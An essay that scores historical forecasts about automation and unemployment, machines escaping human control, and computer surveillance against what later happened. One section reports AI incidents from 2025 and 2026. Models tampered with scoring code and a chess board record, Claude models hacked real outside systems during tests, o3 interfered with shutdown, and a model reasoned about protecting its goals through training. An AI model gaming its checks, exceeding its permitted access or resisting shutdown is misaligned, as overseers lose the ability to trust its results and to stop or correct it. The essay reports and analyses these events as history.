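In *Automation*, the Chicago economist Yale Brozen (1966) called Wiener an amateur social scientist whose predicted decade of ruin was at least 17 years late. In a 1965 lecture, published by Chicago Booth as *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, he pointed out that the number of employed Americans had grown from 59 million in 1949 to 71 million. This is weaker evidence than he implied, because the population had also grown. The share of people aged 16 and over who had a job is a fairer test. Wiener's forecast required that share to collapse, but it barely moved, from 55.4 per cent in 1949 to 56.2 per cent in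 1965.

### Why cheaper production need not cost jobs

If a new machine halves the labour needed to make a shirt, competition between manufacturers passes some of the saving on in lower prices, and some customers buy more shirts. If sales double, the shirt industry needs as many workers as before. Something like this happened in offices in the 1950s. Brozen cites a government study of large firms that had brought in computers, in which 17 offices increased their staff by an average of 7 per cent over four years, although the tasks given to the computers needed fewer people.

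More often customers buy only a few more shirts, and the industry lays people off. But the customers now have money left over, or the manufacturer has higher profits, and somebody spends that money on restaurant meals, haircuts or holidays. The businesses that sell these hire more people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates this with hot dogs and buns. A hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labour make ten of each. If a machine cuts the labour for a hot dog to one unit, some of the cooks can become bakers, and the same 30 units make fifteen of each with everyone still working.

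The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, another Nobel laureate in economics, worked out what happens to wages. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out the result. Imagine an economy that makes one good, and let each unit take *a* hours of labour and *b* units of machinery. Let *w* be the hourly wage and *r* the return that owners of machinery require, both measured in units of the good. Competition pushes the cost of a unit down to its price, so

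*aw* + *rb* = 1, and therefore *w* = (1 − *rb*) / *a*.

If a unit takes two hours of labour and the machinery costs 0.2 units, the wage is 0.8 / 2, or 0.4 units an hour. An invention that halves the labour raises the wage to 0.8. One that instead cuts the machinery cost to 0.1 raises it to 0.45. As long as *r* stays the same, either kind of invention raises wages.

### When the reasoning fails

The argument holds only if somebody spends the savings. If customers and owners hoard the money, or governments cut spending at the wrong moment, total demand falls short and unemployment rises. The commission accepted that this could happen and thought governments could prevent it.

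It also needs workers to move. The commission itself reported that coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and that miners in isolated places often had no other work to go to. Farm productivity rose by 5.7 per cent a year after the war, but farm output rose by only 1.4 per cent because people already had enough to eat. Farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The commission wrote that many of those who left exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

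The most serious problem arises if machines can also do the new jobs. In December 1966 a reviewer of the commission's report in The New York Review of Books compared workers to horses. The United States had about twenty million horses in 1910, and their oats per head had been rising for decades. The reviewer imagined a national commission of horses meeting in 1907, which might well have projected steady growth in employment. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived. Government spending could not have saved the horses' jobs, because extra spending on transport or ploughing went to engines. Horses that owned shares, the reviewer added, would have prospered. Leontief (1979), who also had a Nobel Prize in economics, made the same comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*

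Simon's equation fails at the same point. If *a* falls to zero, the wage drops out of it. Owners could then make money by building more and more machines that need no workers, so the return *r* would not stay constant, and no employer would pay a person more than the cost of a machine that did the same work. This is what Wiener meant by competing with a slave. Both arguments were sound, but Wiener's applied to machines that could replace a worker at everything, and the economists' to machines that could replace a worker at only some things. They disagreed, mostly without saying so, about which kind was coming.

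### Did Wiener's machine ever arrive?

Jonah Sinick, who studied old predictions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, harshly criticised Wiener in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013). Sinick noted that unemployment was around 6 per cent when Wiener was worrying and around 7 per cent in later decades, compared with 20 per cent in the depression. He concluded that Wiener had relied on one argument that felt strong and had not absorbed ordinary economics. He thought Wiener should have asked why others did not share his fears and looked at how earlier inventions had affected employment.

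Some readers replied that events had not refuted Wiener. He had written that, "taking the second revolution as accomplished", the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy. His prediction assumed machines that could do whatever a person of average ability can do, and nobody had built one. One commenter argued that if such machines cost less to run than a worker's minimum wage, no balancing force in the economy would prevent mass unemployment.

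The objection is a good defence of Wiener's economics but not of his forecast. The same commenter had looked for a time scale in Wiener's writings and found none, but Wiener gave one of ten to twenty years in both the letter to Reuther and the book of 1950. He therefore predicted roughly when the machine would exist, as well as what would happen if it did. Liberman thinks he got the date wrong because he seriously underestimated how hard it is to make machines recognise patterns and control complicated movements. If that is right, his largest error was in engineering, the subject he knew best. Simon made a similar mistake. He understood why machines need not cause unemployment, but in 1965 he predicted that within twenty years they would be able to do any work a person could.

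### What the economists understated

In the 1970s many economists considered the question settled. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* quotes a newspaper account in which Lawrence Summers, later US Treasury secretary, remembers the debate at MIT as one between "smart people", including Solow, and "stupid people", including some sociologists. But the sociologist Daniel Bell had been one of the sharper observers. In 1956 he dismissed talk of a jobless population as silly, but warned that many older workers might never again find suitable jobs and that whole areas might become depressed as old industries declined.

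The best test of Bell's point came much later, in Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which studied industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They divided the country into 722 local labour markets and calculated each one's exposure to robots from its mix of industries before the robots came and the rate at which each industry later adopted them. Because a local slump could itself lead factories to change their equipment, they measured adoption by what the same industries did in Europe. They also checked that the exposed places had not already been declining in the same way before 1990.

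The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults with a job by about 0.4 percentage points in an exposed area, compared with less exposed areas, and lowered wages by about 0.8 per cent. After allowing for the benefit of cheaper goods elsewhere in the United States, they estimated that the national share fell by 0.2 points and wages by 0.4 per cent. They put the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. Carmakers used more robots than any other industry, so the damage was heaviest in the places where members of Walter Reuther's union, the United Auto Workers, lived.

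Solow and the commission had expected individuals to suffer, but they saw displacement mainly as a transition between jobs that good policy could shorten. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured changes over periods of up to seventeen years, and the exposed areas had not made up the difference. Akst reports an estimate that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent between 1969 and 2009 after inflation, and by 66 per cent for men who had not finished high school. Imports, early retirement and the 2008 recession contributed to those falls, so machines can't account for the whole decline.

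A loss of 400,000 jobs over many years is about 0.3 per cent of American employment, far from the mass unemployment Wiener forecast. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) used a similar method and found that robots reduced jobs in manufacturing, but employment in services grew by enough to make up for it. German firms mostly kept their existing workers and moved them to other tasks, but hired fewer young people.

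### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared the Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known modern forecast about a single occupation. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, and said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that neural networks would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

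The five years in Hinton's prediction ended in 2021, and the ten in November 2026. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), found that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025 and that vacancies were at an all-time high. The average radiologist earned $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015, which made radiology the second-best-paid medical specialty in the country. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since Hinton's prediction.

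By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, and some had matched or beaten doctors on particular tasks in tests. Mousa gives several reasons why radiologists' jobs did not disappear. Many products detect only one kind of problem, and they often do worse in hospitals whose scanners or patients differ from those in the training data. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software read scans alone. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as advising colleagues, choosing which scan to do and talking to patients. And when scans become quicker to read, doctors order more of them.

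Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his claim about software, but not of his advice about how many doctors to train. A new American medical graduate needs about five years to become a radiologist, so if hospitals had followed his advice in 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have begun to fall in 2022, when there was already a shortage.

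### Forecasts about office jobs

Leaders of AI companies now make much larger claims. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months.

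These forecasts are better than most because they can be proved wrong. Suleyman's runs until August 2027 and Amodei's until May 2030, so neither period has ended. Suleyman was also predicting the automation of tasks, and a job such as a radiologist's can survive the automation of its main task.

So far the national figures show little of what Amodei described. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs" (HRD America, December 2026). "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (Fortune, December 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals by all US employers in an ordinary month. For unemployment to reach 10 per cent,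 about ten million more Americans would have to be out of work. The same economists see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but estimate that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

A count of announced layoffs can overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. Others may stop hiring without laying anyone off. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a slowdown in hiring in the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment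 of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, but higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may still explain part of the fall. The result is more believable because German firms had also adjusted to robots by hiring fewer young people.

Other economists have found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after chatbots became common, they could rule out average effects on pay and hours larger than 1 per cent. Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that wide adoption of AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers and raise unemployment by about half a percentage point during the transition. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu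 expected AI to profitably take over only about 5 per cent of tasks within ten years.

The economists' forecasts can go out of date too. Acemoglu based his on studies of early chatbots, which could not do the long pieces of office and programming work that the systems of 2026 can. If machines approach the ability of an average person across most kinds of work, the horse argument starts to apply, and the steady record of two centuries becomes a weaker guide. AI engineers are better placed than labour economists to judge how close that is, but Wiener and Simon were also well placed, and both thought it was much closer than it was.

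### Scores on the four counts

| Count | Wiener, 1949–50 | Triple Revolution committee, 1964 | Economists, 1962–66 | Hinton, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Wrong for national unemployment, right for some trades and towns | Wrong on private jobs and Black unemployment | Right | Wrong: places and pay rose |
| Size | Far too large | Far too large | About right nationally, too small for exposed towns | Far too large |
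| Timing | Both dates failed | Failed within five years | Right for the 1960s | Five and ten years both passed |
| Cause | Right that machines replace routine judgement, wrong that lost jobs would go unreplaced | Mistook weak demand for the effect of machines | Right, unless machines can do the new jobs too | Right that software would read scans, wrong that reading scans was the whole job |

Government action does not explain why Wiener's warning failed to come true. Unemployment was 3 per cent in the early 1950s, and the government had done nothing about automation that could explain so low a rate. When Congress later set up a commission and cut taxes, the government was trying to bring unemployment down from between 5 and 7 per cent. The economists' prediction looks better than Wiener's partly because of its wording. The commission said that demand could keep up with technology "given adequate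 public policies", so when unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent in 1975, after an oil shock, its members could blame the policies.

Amodei's forecast should not be scored before May 2030. If unemployment has reached 10 per cent by then, a scorer will still have to separate the effect of AI from that of any recession. The best evidence for this will come from the places and occupations that adopted AI late.

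## Early warnings that machines would escape human control

In 1949 Wiener feared that automatic machines would replace workers. In 1951 Alan Turing remarked that people should expect machines to take control one day. By 1960 Wiener also feared that a machine might do great harm while following its instructions, because nobody would understand what it was doing in time to stop it. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that intelligent machines would design still better ones and far surpass human intelligence. In 2000 Bill Joy wrote that robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying devices could wipe out humanity.

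These warnings do not fit neatly into the definition of an outside-field warning. Economists already studied unemployment when Wiener wrote to Reuther about it, but no discipline studied machines that escape control, because no such machines existed. Turing, Wiener and Good were mathematicians who knew the early computers well, so they were as expert as anyone on the engineering. But they were guessing about how people and institutions would behave around such machines. Joy was further outside his field, because he was a software engineer and two of his three subjects were in biology and chemistry.

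### Turing's last paragraph

Turing, whose work in the 1930s laid the foundations of computer science, gave his warning in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Most of the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), is about how to educate a machine. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it with two keys, one standing for pleasure and the other for pain. The machine would keep an index of its past choices and their results to guide its new choices.

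Turing assumed, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, we should therefore expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a people have destroyed their machines for fear of what the machines would become.

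Turing gave no date and did not say whether control by machines would be bad. He also did not explain why the cleverer party would end up in charge, a step that needs an argument because clever people often work for less clever ones.

### Wiener on the wrong purpose

Wiener supplied a better argument in the journal *Science* in May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. His main example was a program at IBM that played checkers (draughts). It scored each position by adding up factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, each multiplied by a weight:

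score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + ...

The programmer chose the factors (*f*), and the program adjusted their weights (*w*) to best fit the wins in its record of past games. After ten to twenty hours of training, it could beat the programmer, sometimes with tactics he had not foreseen.

Wiener also argued that because machines work much faster than people, a programmer may not fully understand what a machine did until after it has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because the body sends no information about its position. Likewise, an operator with a working off switch needs information about what the machine is doing to know when to use it.

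Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who uses a machine they cannot interrupt had better check beforehand that they have given it the aim they truly want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". People are bad at stating their aims. If the owner of a bottle factory programs a machine for maximum output, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that has learned from war games may win on points and destroy the country if the rules of the game differ from what the country wants. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery.

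The machine in these examples has no goals of its own. Wiener also raised an older worry, closer to Turing's, that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, and he recalled clever Greek slaves who must have dominated their Roman masters. But his main argument does not depend on this worry. He was also more careful about dates than he had been in 1949. He reported his friends' prediction that a machine would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but declined to make one himself because he was not a chess expert.

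### Samuel's answer

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the central passage, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

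He said more to Fortune magazine four years later, as Gilbert Burck reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). The program beat him, he said, because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected machines to change their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but thought somebody would first have to show them how. That would take a higher order of understanding than the machine's own, so people would stay in control. He allowed that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

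Samuel's point that machines have no will does not answer Wiener, because the bottle factory in Wiener's example has no will either. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions describes quite well how the trouble would start. A machine with one large aim will follow smaller aims that serve it, and its programmer may dislike some of them.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about understanding, and for a long time the facts supported Samuel. In comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He pointed out that Wiener himself had denied in 1952 that machines posed the danger of an independent will.

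Modern AI has overturned Samuel's claim about understanding, since people can evidently build a capable machine without understanding it better than it understands its task. Engineers train a neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, by running a procedure that adjusts billions of weights until the answers improve. They choose the data and the measure of success, much as Samuel chose his factors, but nobody writes the steps by which the network reaches an answer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic spent years trying to work out those steps. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team would concentrate on more limited safety tools.

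### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

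Good wrote little more about control, and although his paper contains a warning, it opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He estimated that the machine would be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". He became gloomier with age. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" in that opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

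Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each generation of machines is 1.5 times as good at design as the one before, and each improvement is 1.2 times as hard to find. Each generation then takes 80 per cent as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, the next two take 0.8 and 0.64 years, and the endless series would be over within five years unless it hit a physical limit. But if each improvement is twice as hard to find as the last, each generation takes a third longer than the one before, and progress slows even though every machine is better than its designer. Good gave no evidence about which case was more likely.

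His predictions about method were much better. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural net, to learn by positive and negative reinforcement somewhat as a child does, and to be fluent in ordinary language. This roughly describes the AI systems of the 2020s, though most researchers were taking other approaches when he wrote it. He also thought the net might need tiny radio transmitters to connect its parts, but these proved unnecessary.

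### Five years after the chess champion

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined researchers building a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, spending more to make one as intelligent as a baby, and then teaching it to design its successor. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but said he might be wrong. In the 1965 paper, he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century.

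In 1973 Donald Michie, who directed the department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh University, reported in the magazine Computers and Automation that Good expected the ultraintelligent machine no more than five years after a program could defeat the world chess champion. Michie agreed, but preferred to say that "if we could program world championship chess then we could program anything".

On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Good's five years therefore ended in May 2002. Deep Blue could only play chess, and in 2002 no computer could hold a sensible conversation or reliably describe a photograph. Good had not said when a program would beat the champion, so the 25-year wait for Deep Blue doesn't count against him, but the five-year gap he predicted was much too short.

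He and Michie were wrong about what chess required. Michie wrote that master play depended heavily on abstraction, generalisation and learning, and that programs would need radical advances in machine intelligence to reach it, not just better hardware and programming. If that were true, a chess champion would be most of the way to a general intelligence. Deep Blue reached that level by examining about 200 million positions a second on special chips, with a scoring formula that its engineers refined with help from grandmasters. Samuel had predicted this in 1964, when he told Fortune that if anyone built a championship chess program, it would win in the same way as his checkers program, through memory, accuracy and speed.

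Good's prediction comes closer but still fails if the five years are counted from when a program reached championship strength through general learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in December 2017, teaching itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Five years later, in December 2022, OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days earlier, and it made elementary mistakes in arithmetic and was nowhere near superior to people "in all departments of thought", as Michie had put it.

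| Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Wiener's friends, 1960: a machine plays master chess | 1970 to 1985 | Happened in about 1983 |
| Good, 1962: machines design their own successors and science takes off | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | End of the century | Missed |
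| Good, reported by Michie: five years after a chess champion | 2002 | Missed |

Forecasters were less accurate when the task was less clearly defined. Playing master-level chess is an engineering problem with a clear test, and people working on it gave Wiener a range of dates that turned out to be correct.

### Joy, and the people he left out

In April 2000, Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) dated his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, organism or molecular machine that reproduces could spread without further human help, and a small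 group or one person might be able to release it. He thought scientists should give up the most dangerous research.

Joy thought it quite likely that within 20 years engineers would make the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers, the machines that nanotechnology would use to build things. They had not made it by 2020. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for the intelligent robots he feared.

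John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied how people and organisations use information, replied in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They argued that Joy projected the path of a technology into the future but left out the governments, courts, companies and protesters that would change its course. They cited R. M. Langer, a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat every home and power every car. In 1974 nuclear experts still expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100.

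Brown and Duguid disputed Joy's warnings about biotechnology, nanotechnology and robots. Biotechnology had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, they argued, until European regulators, Indian protesters and Asian boycotts obstructed it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink and faced costs of hundreds of millions after the maize contaminated other crops. Nanotechnology was still almost entirely at the design stage, and anything that copies itself depends on an environment that people can alter. In robotics, computer science was "almost as far as it ever was" from a machine with the learning, language and common sense of a five-year-old. At a conference on humanoid robots in 2000, specialists collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five.

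The runaway organisms and devices that Joy feared have not appeared, and Brown and Duguid were right that theoretical designs in nanotechnology did not mean working machines were close. Their example from farming held only in some places. Public resistance kept most genetically modified crops out of European fields, but in the United States such varieties now cover more than 90 per cent of the land under maize, soybeans and cotton. Their remark about the five-year-old held for about twenty years, until language models learned to converse, write programs and follow instructions. They had also said that software agents were useful for sorting data but poor at tasks calling for judgement or initiative, which made them partners rather than rivals. By 2026 companies were selling agents that worked for hours without supervision. Brown and Duguid had accused Joy of extending a trend too far, but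 they made a similar mistake here by assuming that progress would remain slow.

The reply to Joy ended with the hope that he would "be proved wrong" because society acted, and with the claim that this would make it all the more right to have raised the alarm. His warning would then be a self-defeating forecast. That possibility is a sensible reason to listen to him, but it also makes the reply hard to disprove, because only a catastrophe could show that society had failed to respond.

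### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

There are now many cases like Wiener's bottle factory. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found in "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking" (June 2025) that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes got high scores by tampering with the scoring. When asked to make a program run faster, for example, it altered the software that measured the time. It cheated in ways like this in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, and in fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts at a larger set of other tasks. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), by Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues, reports that some models told to win at chess against a much stronger program altered the record of the position on the board instead of playing better moves.

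The incidents companies disclosed in 2026 were more serious because they affected outsiders. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers intended, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company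 during testing", August 2026; The Indian Express, "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", September 2026).

These cases closely match Wiener's warning. The testers wanted the models to break into systems inside a simulation, but the models carried on outside it and broke in before anyone intervened. Human error also played a large part, since people assigned the hacking and made a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic was judging its own product, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its own models' faults. Testers look for failures, however, so none of this evidence shows how often models behave this way in everyday use.

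The experiments on shutdown come closer to Samuel's question about will. In 2025 Palisade Research gave the model o3 a series of math problems and warned it that a shutdown was coming. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown and went on to the next problem, although it had been told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment, and the interference disappeared when they stated plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. They interpreted the interference as an attempt to finish the work under confusing orders, not as an urge to survive. Palisade's later experiments weaken this explanation somewhat, because several newer models still interfered in some runs despite explicit instructions not to.

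"GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior", published in October 2026 by Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deception, described a Chinese model that occasionally reasoned, without any prompting, about how its actions during training would shape later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Samuel could still call these subsidiary intentions. But Apollo is concerned that the same reasoning would protect a bad goal as readily as a good one, in which case it would hardly matter to the developers whose intention it had originally been.

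As of December 2026, nobody has reported an AI system that its operators were permanently unable to stop. Brown and Duguid's argument about environments helps explain this. The most capable models run on expensive chips in data centres that companies own, so the companies can switch them off. The argument is weaker for models whose developers publish the weights, since anybody can copy them and nobody can recall them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that the best of these models was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

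Governments have started to react to AI as Brown and Duguid expected, though unevenly. CBS News reported in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (October 2026) that the American consumer protection agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. European legislators had just postponed their AI law's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

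### Warners and critics on the four counts

| | Direction | Size | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Not borne out | Gave no measure | Gave no date | Did not explain how cleverer machines would gain power |
| Wiener, 1960 | Right: systems pursue purposes their makers did not intend | Incidents so far are far smaller than the disasters he described | Gave no date; clear cases came decades later | Largely right |
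| Good, 1962 to 1973 | No intelligence explosion yet | Cannot be scored yet | Every date missed | Right about neural nets and learning, wrong about chess |
| Joy, 2000 | No runaway machines or organisms so far | Far too large so far | Assemblers missed; 2030 still to come | Untested |
| Samuel, 1960 to 1981 | Right for decades, then wrong about unintended behaviour | Right so far that the worst fears were excessive | Right up to 1981 | Wrong that people must understand a machine's abilities before it can have them |
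| Brown and Duguid, 2001 | Right so far | Right so far | Underestimated AI after about 2020 | Partly right: public resistance slowed some crops, but technical difficulty held back robots |

Critics of the warnings deserve only modest credit for the absence of a disaster. No machine with broad abilities existed in 1970 or 2000, so nobody could have lost control of one. For the same reason, the people who gave the warnings can't claim to have prevented the harm in those years. Society's response can be tested only from the 2020s, when companies began to give capable systems access to other people's computers.

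## Computer engineers on data banks and surveillance, 1966 to 1975

Wiener and Good worried about machines that people could not control. In the 1960s other computer engineers began to worry about how much the people who controlled the machines could learn about everybody else. These warnings came from outside the field of privacy, which already had its own specialists, mostly lawyers and political scientists. The engineers got a public hearing because some economists wanted better statistics.

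### The National Data Center

Many American government agencies collected statistics in the early 1960s, each in its own format, and some threw away the raw figures after publishing the totals. In April 1965, a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles asked the Budget Bureau to set up a National Data Center. The center would gather the agencies' computer files in one place and run calculations on them for researchers.

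The planners disagreed about how far to centralise the data, according to Walter Yorsz's *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center* (1976), a thesis based on interviews with them. Edgar Dunn, who wrote a second report for the Budget Bureau, thought it mattered more for agencies to record their data in compatible ways. Reels of magnetic tape were easy to carry, so anyone who needed two compatible files could bring them together even if they were kept in different buildings.

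The planners wanted the centre to hold statistical records, not police or security files, and outsiders would see only totals. But an economist who wants to know how schooling affects income has to join each person's census answers to that person's tax return. Somebody must therefore keep a name or number that identifies each person, at least until the records are joined.

Neither Ruggles nor Dunn mentioned privacy in their reports. Raymond Bowman, the Budget Bureau's head of statistics, told Congress that statisticians took confidentiality so much for granted that "it didn't get mentioned. I am very sorry." He was answering Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey congressman who held three days of hearings in July 1966. Gallagher feared that the centre would grow into a collection of dossiers, and complained that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets". Newspapers and magazines took his side.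 The media scholar Jennifer Holt, in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, mentions a Look magazine article on whether the data bank would kill readers' freedom.

Holt describes the centre as President Johnson's proposal. Yorsz found that only a handful of people had worked on it and few officials cared much about it, which helps explain why it collapsed so quickly. The plan had effectively failed by the autumn of 1966, although senators continued to hold hearings until 1968.

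### Baran on linked computers

Paul Baran, who testified on the last day, was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. A few years earlier he had found a way to send messages through a network in small blocks that can take different routes. Engineers now call this packet switching, and the internet depends on it.

Baran warned that many large computer systems, if connected, "can pose the danger of loss of the individual's right to privacy". This problem was wider than the one Gallagher was investigating. If police forces, hospitals and credit bureaus linked their own computers by telephone line, someone could assemble a dossier without any National Data Center.

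*The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a post on a blog about the history of computer security, includes extracts from Baran's testimony. He wanted operators to scramble data both in storage and on telephone lines, check programs for secret entrances, record who had asked for what, and have a person look at any unusual run of requests. He also wanted rules about which systems could query which others, set before linking systems became widespread. Most of these safeguards are now ordinary practice in computer security.

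Representative Frank Horton asked whether Congress could require a computer that would release only statistics. Baran said this would be possible if you knew in advance every question you would ever want to ask, but otherwise you would have to keep the raw records. He expected computers to become perhaps 10,000 times as powerful, a level the fastest machines reached by about 1993. He would promise only to make breaking in so expensive that nobody would think it worthwhile.

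In *Remarks on the Question of Privacy* (1967), a talk about automating mental health records, Baran predicted that organisations would link their systems because it was cheaper and worked better, and that the systems would at first lack adequate safeguards. He gave a reason from his own profession in *On the Engineer's Responsibility in Protecting Privacy* (1968). Engineers learn to do the job they are given as cheaply as possible, and privacy costs extra.

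### Armer and the candy bar

Paul Armer, another RAND computer specialist, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 6 February 1968 about a future in which people would pay for almost everything electronically. In *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society*, Armer (1968) named four attributes that determine how much a payment system threatens privacy: the share of transactions it records, the amount of detail in each record, how centralised the records are, and how fast they reach the central computer. Speed matters mainly for tracking people's movements, because information about where someone is quickly goes out of date.

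On this scale a cheque in 1968 was fairly harmless. The bank's machines could read the amount and the bank and account numbers, but someone had to look at the cheque itself to find out whom you had paid. At the other extreme, a system that immediately sent every detail of every purchase to one computer would record where you were each time you bought a candy bar.

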